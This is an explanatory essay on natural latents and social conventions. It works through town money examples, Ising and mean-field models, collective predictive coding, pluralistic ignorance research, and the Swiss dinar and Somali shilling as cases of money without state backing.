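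We can file the two towns' records in this way, with one question for each group asking what its nine records show. If a notebook holding Aston's choice has the tags $A_1$ and $A_2$, the clerk fetches 0.0046 bits more than the theoretical minimum to answer a question about $A_1$ alone. If the notebook holds both towns' choices and has all four tags, the clerk fetches 1.0046 bits more than the minimum for the same question, because Barford's choice is fetched unnecessarily. With no shared notebook, each group's own notebook has to include the town's choice, so the clerk fetches it twice for a visitor who asks about $A_1$ and $A_2$ together. The filing system that keeps the two towns apart therefore requires the fewest extra bits of these options. If both towns also accepted silver, and there had been some doubt about this, that fact would belong in a notebook with all four tags.

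Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents*, show that, given a good condensation, a subset of the observables has a natural latent of the strong kind when nearly everything its members share is shared by all of them, with no finer structure inside the subset. In the example, Aston's groups meet this condition, but the two towns together do not, because each town is a finer structure within the whole. They also show that any natural latent gives a condensation with at most about double the error.

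### Who draws the boundary?

Both repairs require someone to say which observables belong together. Redundancy fails if the observer makes the community too big and includes even one group from Barford. If she makes it too small, redundancy still holds, but the latent may include extra content. For example, the natural latent over the residents of a single street would contain Aston's money along with whatever else they share, such as the name of a noisy dog.

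*Natural Latents* assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on at least one way to divide the world into observables, so its mathematics doesn't determine which division to use. Demski says that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on them. According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's approach too objective and prefers a more "intersubjective" picture, in which agents can share concepts even if no way of representing things is universally correct. But Demski adds that the mathematics of condensation doesn't yet reflect this preference, because it too gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct.

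A reader of *Natural Latents: The Math* illustrated the problem with three boxes of doughnuts. All three have the same ratio of big to small doughnuts, but only the first two have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate. The reader asked whether the extra similarity between those two means that the three boxes have no natural latent. Someone suggested in reply treating size and flavour as separate variables, so that size has a natural latent over all three boxes and flavour doesn't. They admitted that this is a little too easy, since a determined searcher could find something shared by almost any collection of objects. Given 200 each of car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers, a good method should find that they don't form a category.

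Later in the exchange, the same person proposed that most of the division comes from space and time, since causes act locally and an observer's senses are in one place. This works well for two towns separated by a river, but less well for players of an online game who live in forty countries and share a currency.

### Can the data supply it?

Records of one custom are not enough to find the boundary. Half the time, both towns will have picked the same thing, and their records will look alike. They are still two communities with respect to money, because they agree by coincidence, and if Aston switched, Barford wouldn't follow. If the towns picked differently, a mixed sample without addresses will show about as many shells as beads, as it would if nobody had a convention.

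Many customs together are much more informative. Suppose the towns also tossed coins to decide which side of the path to walk on, which day to hold the market, and so on. Two people from the same town will match on about 82% of these questions, because either both records are right ($0.9^2$) or both are wrong ($0.1^2$). Two people from different towns will match on about half. Without conventions, every pair will match on about half, so we can tell the three situations apart.

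If we know what each town does, we can tell which town a resident lives in by observing them on nine customs that differ between the towns, and we will be wrong about once in 1,100 cases. The calculation is the same as for nine residents and one custom, with people and customs swapped.

The swap suggests a way to find communities and their practices together. We can work out each town's customs from its people if we know who lives where, and we can work out where each person belongs if we know the customs. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* mentions a clustering scheme of this kind, still at the whiteboard stage, that uses two sets of latents. Each set is natural over different variables, given the other set.

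In *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, Gürkan and Suchow (2023) use a model with several answer keys, which they call cultural truths, and infer from the responses which key each person follows. The model doesn't fix the number of keys in advance. They tried it on judgements about risks, healthy food, leadership, first impressions of faces, and humour, and found that it predicted the degree of consensus better than the established approach.

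I would be cautious about reading communities off such results.

A practice needs people who keep it up partly because of one another, and matching answers don't show that they do. People who find the same jokes funny form a cluster in the data, but they may never have met, and none of them laughs because the others do.

The search is also large, because the number of possible subsets doubles with every observable. A village of 300 people contains more possible communities than there are atoms in the observable universe. *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) tries a shortcut on language models, attaching each candidate concept to the observables it correlates with. One test used artificial data with eight observables and seven hidden yes-or-no facts. One fact concerned all eight observables, two concerned half of them each, and four concerned an adjacent pair each, like a country with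 provinces and towns. With candidate concepts from a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks data into features, only a few of which are active at a time), the shortcut got 86% of the way to the score of the true answer.

On random stretches of web text, none of the methods Kirchner compared found anything worth sharing. Kirchner attributes this to using word positions as the observables, since the fifth word of one random passage has no particular relation to the fifth word of another. The tests on text had 50,000 samples for measuring correlations, but Aston tossed a coin to choose its money only once, so an observer has to make do with Aston's other customs, or with other towns, in place of repeated tosses.

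### Border residents

Some people belong to both communities. Suppose families on the border between Aston and Barford keep accounts in both towns' money. A group of nine such families reveals both choices. $C_A$ is then a natural latent over the groups from Aston and the border, and $C_B$ over the groups from Barford and the border. The definition allows this because the chosen subsets may overlap.

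Methods for finding the subsets have more trouble. In Gürkan and Suchow's model, each respondent follows exactly one cultural truth. But a border resident might know both towns' customs as well as anybody and answer each survey question for one town or the other at random. If the towns differ on half the questions, she will match Aston's key 90% of the time where they agree and 50% of the time where they differ, or 70% overall. The formula of Romney and colleagues then gives her a competence of 0.4 in Aston's culture, compared with 0.8 for an ordinary resident. She would get the same low score in Barford, although she knows more than anyone else in either town.

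In *Research Directions in Condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) considers overlapping subsets in general. In one example, each observation is the sum of the rolls of two biased dice drawn from a larger set, and each die contributes to many observations. Every observation therefore belongs to two subsets, one for each die, much as a border family belongs to two towns. Under suitable conditions, the biases can still be recovered. If two people each find a nearly perfect condensation of the same data, and the subsets within each condensation differ from one another by enough members, their latents should pair off one to one. If the subsets are too similar for that, each of one person's latents is still determined by a small number of the other's.

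The weaker result may be the best available where customs change gradually. If each village in a long valley does things slightly differently from the last, two ethnographers who divide the valley at different places will describe different communities, and neither will be wrong. Eisenstat studies a mathematical version of this, a random walk cut into intervals at different points, and suggests that each variable in one description can be recovered with fair confidence from a few in the other. Whether anything stronger holds is an open question.

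A border can also create a connection that belongs to neither town. Suppose a moneychanger sets up a stall there if, and only if, the towns use different money. Neither the stall nor Barford's records alone are evidence about Aston's choice, but together they determine it. This is a simple example of Demski's point that some data can't be condensed perfectly, or even approximately. Ignoring mistakes in the records, the clerk at the information desk could file Aston's choice under Aston and the stall, and Barford's under Barford and the stall. But a visitor who asks only whether the stall is open then gets two bits of notebook for a one-bit answer. Kirchner's shortcut would miss the connection because the stall isn't correlated with either town's choice alone.

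## Does a shared convention account for all the correlation between people?

Aston chose its money by tossing a coin, and each resident then followed the result without looking at anybody else, so mediation held automatically. Real conventions rarely start this way. The baker and the bus driver each take shells because the other will, so each person's conduct depends on what the others do. It isn't obvious that conditioning on any variable could make their choices independent.

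Physicists have long studied a version of this problem in magnets, whose atoms line up although nothing outside the magnet sets their direction.

### Copying the neighbours

The Ising model is a simplified magnet. Picture a large square grid with a tiny magnet at each point, which points either up ($s_i = +1$) or down ($s_i = -1$). Arrangements in which neighbours agree are more likely:

$$P(s) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} s_i s_j\Big).$$

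The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the influence. In a town, each resident would look at the four nearest households before choosing between shells and beads.

When $\beta$ is small, distant magnets are practically independent, so there is nothing for a latent to explain. Above about $\beta = 0.44$, most of the grid settles into one direction, and even very distant regions usually match. Distant regions are close to independent given this consensus direction, which can be read from any large enough region. The consensus direction is therefore a natural latent over distant regions, even though nothing outside the magnets causes it.

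The consensus direction is not a natural latent over neighbouring magnets, because someone who knows it can still learn a lot about a magnet from its neighbours. At $\beta = 2/3$, about 99.3% of the magnets point the consensus way. But if we know a magnet's four neighbours, and $k$ is the number that point up minus the number that point down, the odds that the magnet points up are $e^{2\beta k}$ to 1. These odds are about 207 to 1 with four neighbours up, and even with two up and two down. The rest of the grid doesn't affect them, so also knowing the consensus adds nothing.

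Białas, Korcyl and Stebel (2023), in *Mutual information of spin systems from autoregressive neural networks*, measured how much information two parts of such a grid share. Away from the critical value of $\beta$, the shared information was a term proportional to the length of the border between the parts, plus a constant that was zero for small $\beta$ and one bit for large $\beta$. That bit is the consensus direction. Because the direction has only one bit of entropy, knowing it can remove at most one bit of the shared information, so at least the whole border term remains as mediation error.

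The border can be very long. One division they tried was a chessboard, with the black squares in one part and the white squares in the other, so that every magnet sat on the border. The shared information then grew with the area of the grid. An observer who put a street's odd house numbers in one batch and its even numbers in the other would have the same problem, because next-door neighbours would be in opposite batches. Two small random samples from a large town are much safer, since few people in them will live next door to each other.

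### Copying everyone

The model is easier to solve if each person responds equally to everybody in town. Physicists call this the mean-field or Curie–Weiss model. Let $m$ be the average choice, which is $+1$ if everyone uses shells, $-1$ if everyone uses beads and 0 for an even split. Each resident's odds of choosing shells are $e^{2Km}$ to 1, where $K$ is the strength of the influence. The average choice of people with those odds is $\tanh(Km)$, and it has to equal the $m$ they are responding to:

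$$m = \tanh(Km).$$

For small $m$, $\tanh(Km)$ is approximately $Km$. If $K$ is less than 1, a slight majority for shells therefore shrinks, and the only solution is $m = 0$. If $K$ is greater than 1, a slight majority grows until $m$ reaches one of two stable solutions, which are equal in size and opposite in sign.

| $K$ | Size of $m$ | Residents who follow the majority | Doubt about the convention after seeing one resident |
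|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 50% (no convention) | – |
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 75% | 0.81 bits |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 93% | 0.37 bits |
| 2 | 0.96 | 98% | 0.15 bits |

Aston's residents, who were right nine times in ten, correspond to $K \approx 1.37$.

In this model something does make people exactly independent. Let $S$ be the number of residents who use shells minus the number who use beads, and $n$ the population. The model gives each arrangement a probability proportional to $e^{KS^2/2n}$. For a number $z$ drawn from a standard bell curve,

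$$e^{KS^2/2n} = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[e^{zS\sqrt{K/n}}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\prod_i e^{z s_i\sqrt{K/n}}\Big].$$

The right-hand side describes a town where residents ignore one another and each responds separately to a hidden signal $z$ (whose distribution must be reweighted so that the probabilities sum to 1). *A surrogate by exchangeability approach to the Curie-Weiss model* (Barhoumi-Andréani, Butzek and Eichelsbacher, 2023) bases its analysis on this property and notes that the Ising model lacks it.

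So a snapshot of the town cannot show whether its residents copy one another or obey a signal, but an experiment could. If we pay a few residents to use beads, others will gradually switch to beads if they copy one another, but not if they obey a signal.

Nobody can recover the exact value of $z$ from a group of residents, so the direction of the majority is a better candidate for a natural latent. It mediates well but not perfectly. At $K = 1.5$, two halves of a large town share about 0.045 bits once we know the direction, because a chance surplus of shell users in one half makes people in the other half more likely to use shells. That figure stays the same however large the town is, whereas on the grid the error grows with the border. Two groups of nine from a town of ten thousand share almost nothing beyond the direction.

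*Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I* (Brock and Durlauf, 2001) develops the economic version of this model. People choose between two actions, and each person has a private preference but also wants to do what they expect others to do. When social influence is above a certain strength, the model has several equilibria. Two towns with the same preferences can therefore behave very differently, and convention alone would account for the difference.

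### Conventions as joint inference

The mean-field model explains how a group can settle on something, but its members only imitate. Tadahiro Taniguchi, who works on robots that acquire language, has proposed that a group's symbols are the result of an inference which its members carry out together. This is the collective predictive coding hypothesis. It treats the symbol as a latent variable $w$ in a model of everyone's observations $s_1, \dots, s_N$:

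$$p(s_1, \dots, s_N, w) = p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(s_i \mid w).$$

No one person sees all the observations needed to work out the best $w$. *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models* (Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues, 2023) shows how two agents can do it by talking. Suppose Ana and Ben are looking at the same fruit from different sides. Ana picks a name at random, choosing each name with the probability that it is right given what she sees. Ben compares it with the name he is using now. If Ana's name explains what he sees at least as well, he adopts it. If it explains what he sees only a third as well, he adopts it with probability one third. Once they have gone through all the objects, Ben updates his idea of what each name means, and they swap roles. They only need to know that they are looking at the same object, and neither has to tell the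 other whether a name was correct.

The rule works because of a cancellation. Write $L_A(w)$ and $L_B(w)$ for how probable Ana's and Ben's views are if the right name is $w$. Somebody who could see through both pairs of eyes would give each name a probability proportional to $p(w)L_A(w)L_B(w)$. Ana proposes a name $v$ with probability proportional to $p(v)L_A(v)$. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution, accepts a move from $w$ to $v$ with probability

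$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(v)L_A(v)L_B(v)\cdot p(w)L_A(w)}{p(w)L_A(w)L_B(w)\cdot p(v)L_A(v)}\right) = \min\left(1, \frac{L_B(v)}{L_B(w)}\right).$$

Only things that Ben knows remain. In the long run, the names they use follow the distribution that the all-seeing observer would have calculated. On pictures of handwritten digits and fruit, pairs of artificial agents formed categories and shared names about as well as a system with access to both agents' internal states.

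Later papers extend the idea to whole societies. *Generative Emergent Communication* (Taniguchi, Ueda et al., 2025) describes language as an inference of this kind made by everyone who speaks it. *System 0/1/2/3* (Taniguchi, Hirai et al., 2025) includes making rules and agreements among the ways groups adapt collectively. If this is right, a convention is a latent variable for the people who share it as well as for anyone who studies them.

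The comparison with money holds only in part. Ana and Ben can look at a fruit, and its shape and colour are evidence about which category it belongs to. But the sound they attach to the category is arbitrary, and that is the part that resembles money. Residents deciding whether to accept shells have nothing like the fruit to examine and can observe only one another.

The formula also assumes mediation, because the product on the right makes the observations independent given $w$. Fitting a model of this form therefore can't show that the observations are dependent given $w$.

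Hashimoto and Taniguchi (2026), in *Atom as an Agent*, applied the model to a case where this assumption is known to be false, the Ising grid itself. They treated each of 1,024 magnets as an agent that predicts its own direction from one shared number $w$. They trained the agents on snapshots of the grid at 13 temperatures (a low temperature means a large $\beta$), without giving them the temperatures or the rule that neighbours tend to agree. The number the agents learned closely followed the magnets' average direction.

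To test it, they revealed a random quarter of the magnets and predicted the rest through $w$. At the lowest temperature this gained about 0.94 bits per hidden magnet over guessing from each magnet's own past record. At the critical point it gained about 0.40 bits, and at the highest temperature almost nothing. The first figure is nearly the maximum, because when 99.3% of magnets follow the consensus, knowing its direction can add at most 0.942 bits per magnet. However, the test scores the hidden magnets one at a time, so it wouldn't detect the correlation between neighbours that $w$ leaves unexplained. At the critical point, a magnet points up 97% of the time when four neighbours are up and half the time when two are up and two are down, and $w$ doesn't capture this difference.

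In a second experiment, the magnets had to reach agreement through a naming game. One magnet proposed a value of $w$ based on its own direction, its four neighbours each accepted or rejected it by Ben's rule, and $w$ changed only if all four accepted. The magnets began with random associations between $w$ and up or down. After 60 rounds of proposals and learning, their associations were almost the same everywhere, although each magnet had interacted only with its neighbours.

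The guarantee for two agents doesn't hold in this game. Hashimoto and Taniguchi note that if every magnet had the same likelihood function, the game would settle on the beliefs supported by the evidence of five magnets rather than 1,024. The group learns what $w$ means, but in any one snapshot it is far less certain of $w$'s value than its pooled evidence justifies.

### Families, newspapers and courts

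Real societies have many more connections than either the grid or the mean-field town. Married couples in Aston are one example. Each record still shows the town's money with probability 0.9, but half the time one spouse copies the other's record. Given the town's choice of money, the two spouses' records share about 0.11 bits of information. If we put one spouse from each of nine couples in one batch and the other spouses in a second batch, the batches share $9 \times 0.11 \approx 1$ bit that the convention doesn't explain, which is about as much as it does explain.

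The easy fix is to always put both spouses in the same batch, which removes the error. This is the same as choosing distant regions of the grid, and it works for any local connection, such as a shared street or workplace.

Suppose a newspaper reports that forged shells are in circulation, and half of Aston reads it. Readers at opposite ends of the town will start refusing shells on the same morning, so their behavior is correlated even though they live far apart. If everybody had read the story, it would be redundant across the town and could be included in the latent. Since only half did, it is redundant only among the readers, who for this purpose are a community within the town.

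Enforcement is different because each official relies on the one before. A police officer arrests a drinker, a prosecutor reads the officer's report, and a magistrate reads the prosecutor's file. If the officer applies the rule correctly 19 times in 20 and the magistrate always follows the officer, their decisions share 0.29 bits of information that the rule doesn't account for, because they make the same mistakes. An observer who already knows the officer's decision therefore learns nothing more about the law from the magistrate's.

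Institutions also depend on one another. A landlord who wants rent in shells relies on both the money and the law of leases. *Coupled Ising models and interdependent discrete choices under social influence (2011)* joins two copies of the model, one for each of two choices that affect each other. If the observables include both what people pay with and what they sign, the convention about money can't account for everything that two people's conduct has in common. The two conventions together may account for it, but they form a larger latent.

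Mediation was left out of the argument that laws are natural latents because independence would hold only given many lower-level facts. Whether adding such facts to the background can make mediation hold depends on what they are about. In Aston, adding who is married to whom doesn't help, because spouses still copy each other and the 0.11 bits remain. Adding what each copying couple recorded does make the spouses independent, but if the town has 300 couples, the background then contains about 150 reports of what people use as money. Anyone with that background already knows the town's convention, so the latent has no uncertainty left to resolve and could be replaced by a constant.

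The remedy works for facts that affect conduct without revealing the convention. Suppose barter is common in one district, where records are right 82% of the time, and rare in another, where they are right 98% of the time. If we know the convention but not the district, two people from the same district share about 0.003 bits of information. Once we also know the district, the correlation vanishes. An observer who knows only the district is still completely unsure whether the town uses shells or beads. Differences between social classes may often be like this, but copying within a family isn't, because relatives copy the convention itself.

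Part of the translation guarantee still holds when mediation fails. By the first theorem in *Natural Latents*, a foreign observer who has accounted for all the correlation in Aston, marriages included, must still know what its money is. But the convention is no longer guaranteed to include everything else that can be read off each of the observables. With a mediation error of one bit, the bound allows for some other yes-or-no fact that can be read off the nine couples in each batch but that the convention gives no information about.

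### What is it that people share?

So far we have used a person's conduct as a proxy for what is in their head. But many people can act against their own opinions at once. In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately hold one opinion, believe that most others hold the opposite, and act in line with that supposed majority view.

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports an experiment with 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 people from the same area. When asked anonymously whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, 87% agreed. The men could earn money by guessing how many others in their session had agreed. About three quarters guessed too low, although the average man knew half the people in the room. In a national survey of about 1,500 young married men, 82% agreed and 92% underestimated the figure. Only 4%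 had a wife who was working outside the home.

The men might have been giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To check, the researchers asked some of the national sample only how many statements on a list they supported, which hides the answer to any single one. The estimate was still 80%. A later survey of students in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely replicated the underestimation, but found a different pattern for questions about the effect on the family.

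An observer would learn from almost any large batch of households that women there stay at home, and from any large batch of secret ballots that men approve of women working. The observer could not infer either fact from the other kind of evidence, just as with the market stalls and questionnaires in Guala's hyperinflation example.

The mean-field model shows how such a gap can last. Adding a private preference $h$ for the new practice, as Brock and Durlauf do, gives $m = \tanh(Km + h)$, where $+1$ now stands for the new practice and $-1$ for the old. Let $K = 1.5$ and $h = 0.2$. If people ignored one another, 60% would choose the new practice. But there is a stable solution at $m \approx -0.65$, in which 82% keep to the old one. If $h rises to 0.21$, that solution disappears, even though what people would do if left to themselves hardly changes. The town then moves to the remaining solution,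 in which 96% follow the new practice.

Everyone in this model is right about what other people do. They would misjudge what others approve of if they inferred it from behavior, which is a natural mistake when nobody discusses their views. Most of the Saudi men surveyed said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives. Those who frequently discussed it had only small misperceptions.

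Correcting the mistake changed behaviour. Bursztyn and colleagues told a random half of the men in their Riyadh experiment how many people in their session had really agreed, then offered everyone a choice between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching app. The information raised the share who chose the app from 23% to 32%. Three to five months later, wives of the informed men were 10 percentage points more likely to have applied for a job outside the home, from a base of 6%. These effects are large for an intervention that gave men a single number, but small compared with the gap between 87% and 4%. A man can believe that women should be allowed to work without wanting his own wife to, and a wife can only work if there is a job for her.

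### What does common knowledge add?

Lewis's definition requires a convention to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Redundancy looks like a much weaker condition, since it requires only that each person's conduct reveal the convention to an observer.

The gap closes if we change the observables from what people do to what they know, and allow no errors, because exact redundancy then amounts to common knowledge. Let $X_1$ be everything Ana knows and $X_2$ everything Ben knows, and suppose they both understand the situation. If $\Lambda$ is exactly redundant, each of them can work it out. Ana also knows that Ben's information must give the same answer, so she knows that he knows it. Ben can reason about her in the same way, and this reasoning repeats at every level.

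A shared convention doesn't account for all the correlation between people when there are small errors. Suppose that each of 300 Aston residents has privately watched nine purchases. A resident who saw at least six made with the same money will be more than 99% sure of the town's money, and each resident has about a 99.2% chance of being both this sure and right. The chance that all 300 are sure and right is only 8%. It is therefore safe to bet that any one resident knows the town's money, but a mistake to assume that they all do. A resident who needed everybody else to be sure before acting would have good reason to wait.

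Buying bread doesn't require this, because the buyer only needs one baker to accept the shells, but switching a convention often does. When Sweden changed from driving on the left to driving on the right in September 1967, a driver who had privately heard of the plan and believed that most others had too would still have been foolish to switch sides without being confident that the others also believed most drivers had heard. The government advertised the day and the hour to the whole country, so every driver knew what every other driver had been told. The Saudi experiment gave the true figure to only half the men and needed no such announcement, because a man can sign his wife up for an app without his neighbours doing the same at that moment.

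## Where are money and ownership recorded?

Anyone can find out what a country uses as money at the nearest shop, but they may have to consult a land register to find out who owns a particular house, because the people walking past don't know.

A shopkeeper who takes a banknote from a stranger knows the rule-level fact that such notes are money here, as does everybody else in town. She can check the case-level fact by looking at the note, without knowing who the stranger is or how he got it. A buyer of land does need to know who the seller is and how he got the land, and he can't learn either by looking at the land.

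### Money as expectation and as memory

Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright's *On Money as a Medium of Exchange* (1989) is an influential account of why people accept paper money. In its model, people meet in random pairs and nobody consumes what they produce, so two people who meet can seldom swap directly. Some therefore accept things they have no use for, to trade them later. Even a token with no other use can circulate this way, but only if people expect others to accept it.

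Their simpler version of the model, from 1993, gives the condition in one line. Suppose a stranger has something you want with probability $x$, and independently wants what you have with the same probability. With goods in hand, you can trade in a fraction $x^2$ of meetings. With notes in hand, you need a stranger who has what you want and who takes notes. If a share $\Pi$ of people take them, that happens in a fraction $x\Pi$ of meetings. Notes are therefore worth accepting when

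$$x\Pi > x^2, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \Pi > x.$$

If $x$ is 0.1 and everyone accepts notes, you can trade in one meeting in ten instead of one in a hundred. The notes are worthless if nobody accepts them. Both situations are self-sustaining, and nothing about the paper determines which one occurs.

The share of people who must accept a note for it to stay in use depends on the alternative. If the alternative is barter, notes in this example stay in use as long as more than a tenth of people accept them. But if 90% of traders accept dollars by phone, a trader who can choose should prefer dollars to any note that fewer than 90% accept. Traders can therefore switch from one currency to another while most people still accept the first.

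In *Money Is Memory* (1998), Narayana Kocherlakota proved that anything an economy can achieve with money could also be achieved without it if people knew the full history of everyone they had dealt with, directly or through others. Traders could keep an imaginary balance for each person, raise it when she supplied goods, lower it when she received them, and serve only people in credit. The notes a person holds are a crude physical substitute for that balance.

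In a village with money, everybody has to know which notes count, but they don't have to remember what Ana has done for everybody else, because the notes in her purse hold the rest of the information they need.

### Two currencies without a government

A country's law, central bank and market traders usually recognise the same money, so it is hard to tell which of them an observer should watch. They differed in northern Iraq in the 1990s, a case that Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, described in a 2004 lecture, *The institutions of monetary policy*.

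After the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam Hussein controlled the south of Iraq, and the Kurdish north was in effect a separate territory. Sanctions prevented the regime from importing banknotes, so it printed its own, badly and in huge quantities. Cash in circulation rose from 22 billion dinars at the end of 1991 to 584 billion four years later. In May 1993, the central bank announced that it would withdraw the old 25-dinar note, then the largest, and gave people three weeks to exchange it. Residents of the north, where about five sevenths of these notes circulated, had no opportunity to exchange them and went on using them. People called the notes Swiss dinars, because the printing plates came from Switzerland, and they circulated for ten years with no government, central bank or legal-tender law backing them.

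The central bank's announcement implied that the notes were no longer money, but traders in every northern market still treated them as money. The latent could therefore be inferred from the traders' conduct, while the official record was misleading.

The price traders put on the Swiss dinar also rose, from about 18 to the dollar in May 2002 to about 6 by the beginning of May 2003, when the war ended. King attributes the rise to expectations that the north would stay separate from Saddam's regime and that some future institution would back the notes. The currency rose along with the price of a futures contract that paid out if Saddam lost power by the end of June 2003. The expected backing came in July 2003, when the occupying authority announced a new currency and an exchange rate that valued one Swiss dinar at 150 of Saddam's. This was about half the peak market rate, but more than the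 128 that would have equalised an engineer's wages in the two regions or the 100 that would have equalised the price of shoes.

Price complicates mediation. Two moneychangers in different northern cities would presumably have quoted similar rates and changed them on the same news. Someone who knew only that Swiss dinars were money could still have learned a lot about one moneychanger's rate from the other's. A natural latent over moneychangers would therefore have to include the going rate, which depended on events in Baghdad and Washington as well as on the practice in the north.

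Somalia's currency stayed in use after its state collapsed. The government fell in January 1991 and the central bank was soon looted and in ruins, but on 31 March 1992 a dollar still cost 3,800 Somali shillings, so the notes clearly still had value. Regional governments in Somaliland and Puntland may have supported the shilling at times. Luther and White, in *Positively Valued Fiat Money after the Sovereign Disappears*, identify two periods when no government did, from January to May 1991 and from January 1995 to August 1998. People kept accepting shillings during both periods.

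To explain this, Luther and White borrow an extension of the Kiyotaki–Wright model in which some traders are government agents with orders to accept the notes. The notes can circulate only if these agents make up a large enough share of the population. When the government launched the shilling in 1962, the required share was probably above zero, as it is hard to picture the currency starting without a state. By 1991 it had fallen to zero. They attribute the fall to three decades of habit. A trader who had seen others take shillings yesterday, and knew that they had seen the same, had good reason to expect them to take shillings today.

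King's explanation depends on the expectation of future backing, while theirs depends on past acceptance. Each could be right about the country it covers, since Somalis in the mid-1990s had much less reason than Iraqi Kurds in 2002 to expect such backing.

### What the forgeries show

Somalis habitually accepted notes that looked like shillings, whoever had printed them. Luther and White cite an estimate that private buyers had 481 billion shillings' worth of unofficial notes printed after 1991. One faction leader ordered roughly 165 billion of these shillings from a company in Ottawa. Hiiraan Online's *Somalia to reintroduce Somali shilling after decades of delay* reports a 2017 International Monetary Fund estimate that nearly 98% of the notes in circulation were counterfeit.

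*A Case of Private Supply of Money in Stateless Somalia* (Mubarak, 2002) records that people accepted forged notes. But they refused denominations that had not existed before 1991, according to a George Mason University research abstract (2012), so forgers couldn't keep printing higher denominations. The value of the 1,000-shilling note fell from 30 US cents in 1991 to 3 cents in 2008, and eventually settled at about the cost of producing another one.

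In Searle's formula, the X that counted as money had changed from "a note that the central bank issued" to something like "a note that looks like one the central bank issued". No legislature passed this rule. An observer could have worked it out from almost any market in the country, but would have got it wrong by relying on the old statute.

The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben pointed out that a dollar bill can be counterfeit even if nobody ever detects it, an argument discussed in Mäki (2021), *Reflections on the Ontology of Money*. Whether a note is genuine depends on its history, which sometimes leaves no surviving evidence, but any one trader can reveal whether traders will accept it. In most countries nearly all the notes that traders accept are genuine, but in Somalia almost all of them were counterfeit.

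Where people do care about origin, doubt about it lowers the price. In Iraq, the 10,000-dinar note bearing Saddam's portrait was easy to forge, and it traded for fewer dollars per dinar than the 250-dinar note, which was less worth forging. Holders of genuine 10,000-dinar notes also got the lower rate, because any note of that denomination might be forged.

### The end of the shilling in Mogadishu

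Over the following years, most Somalis moved to dollars, largely through their phones. Frontier Online (2026) describes Mogadishu as one of the few places where poorer households still used shillings every day. That use ended abruptly in April 2026. Dawan Africa's *Mogadishu traders ditch Somali shilling for dollars mobile payments* (2026) reported on 13 April that larger businesses had begun to refuse the notes and smaller vendors had followed. A vendor who can't restock with shillings has no reason to take them from customers.

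Two days later the mayor made refusing the shilling a criminal offence, according to Dawan Africa's *Mogadishu mayor rejecting Somali shilling now a crime* (2026). By then the refusals had spread to Baidoa, where a protester complained on 17 April that the money had been working "the day before yesterday" (Dawan Africa, *Protests erupt in Baidoa over rejection of Somali shilling*, 2026).

The decree didn't restore the currency. Radio Ergo's *Small family savings evaporate overnight as Somali 1,000 shilling notes rejected* (2026) found traders still refusing the notes in mid-May. Habibo Abdirahman Ali, who sold fresh produce in a camp for displaced people, had saved five million shillings, worth about $175 at the rate the report gives. None of her suppliers would take them, and she had closed her shop. If notes are a record of what a person has supplied to others, her neighbours had in effect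 stopped accepting the record of months of her work.

This is roughly what the threshold argument predicts. The shilling could have survived against barter with very few people accepting it, but against mobile dollars it needed nearly everyone to accept it. During the switch, a wholesaler and a vegetable seller would have given different answers about what counted as money in Mogadishu, so that latent was not redundant across traders that week. It became redundant again once they had all switched, but its value had changed from the shilling to mobile dollars.

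The central bank plans to reintroduce the shilling, backed by dollar reserves. The new notes will not have thirty years of habitual use behind them, as the old ones do. Garowe Online's *Somalia’s Currency Crisis Exposes Failures in Central Bank Leadership* (2026) reports that as of November 2026 the bank had set no date and first needed several legal changes, including to the central bank law. allAfrica's *Somalia's Upper House Approves Amendments to Central Bank Law* (2026) reports that the upper house passed amendments to that law on 1 December by 27 votes to none.

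### One word, two latents

In June 2026, a shopkeeper in a Baidoa camp told Radio Ergo (2026), "I have money, but I can't buy anything with it." His meaning is clear, even though he would be contradicting himself if money were whatever people currently trade with.

Guala, Noyes and Keil (2025), in *Money on My Mind*, tested how people use the word "money". In their first experiment, 195 people recruited online read about "post-America", a society living in what was the United States after a virus has destroyed its government. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury are gone. People trade cigarettes for goods, expect others to accept them, and can use nothing else this way. Halfway through, the society switches to shells. Other participants read a version that started with shells. Participants rated three statements about each object from 1 (total disagreement) to 6 (total agreement).

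| Average rating out of 6 | "This is money" | "This counts as money in post-America" | "This was created for the purpose of being money" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old dollar bills | 3.75 | 1.57 | 5.12 |
| Cigarettes or shells, while in use | 4.48 | 5.61 | 2.10 |
| Cigarettes or shells, while not in use | 1.62 | 1.73 | 1.48 |

The average rating of 3.75 for dollar bills mostly reflects disagreement among participants, not lukewarm agreement. About 37% gave the bills a 6 and 28% gave them a 1. Among people at the two extremes, one person's answer would be a poor guide to another's. Yet participants hardly disagreed about what counted as money *in post-America*, so they differed over the word "money" rather than over the society.

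Participants might have still counted dollar bills as money because they had used them all their lives. To rule this out, Guala and colleagues repeated the experiment with an imaginary island whose currency, "kayan", was an X-shaped piece of metal. After a change of regime, the islanders abandoned it for shells. On average, participants rated the metal crosses 3.68 as kayan and the shells 4.32, and their answers split the same way as before. Across the two experiments, roughly 40% of people went only by an object's current role, 25% only by what it was made for, and 30% by both. In the second experiment, neither a background in economics nor any other personal characteristic the researchers checked predicted how people answered.

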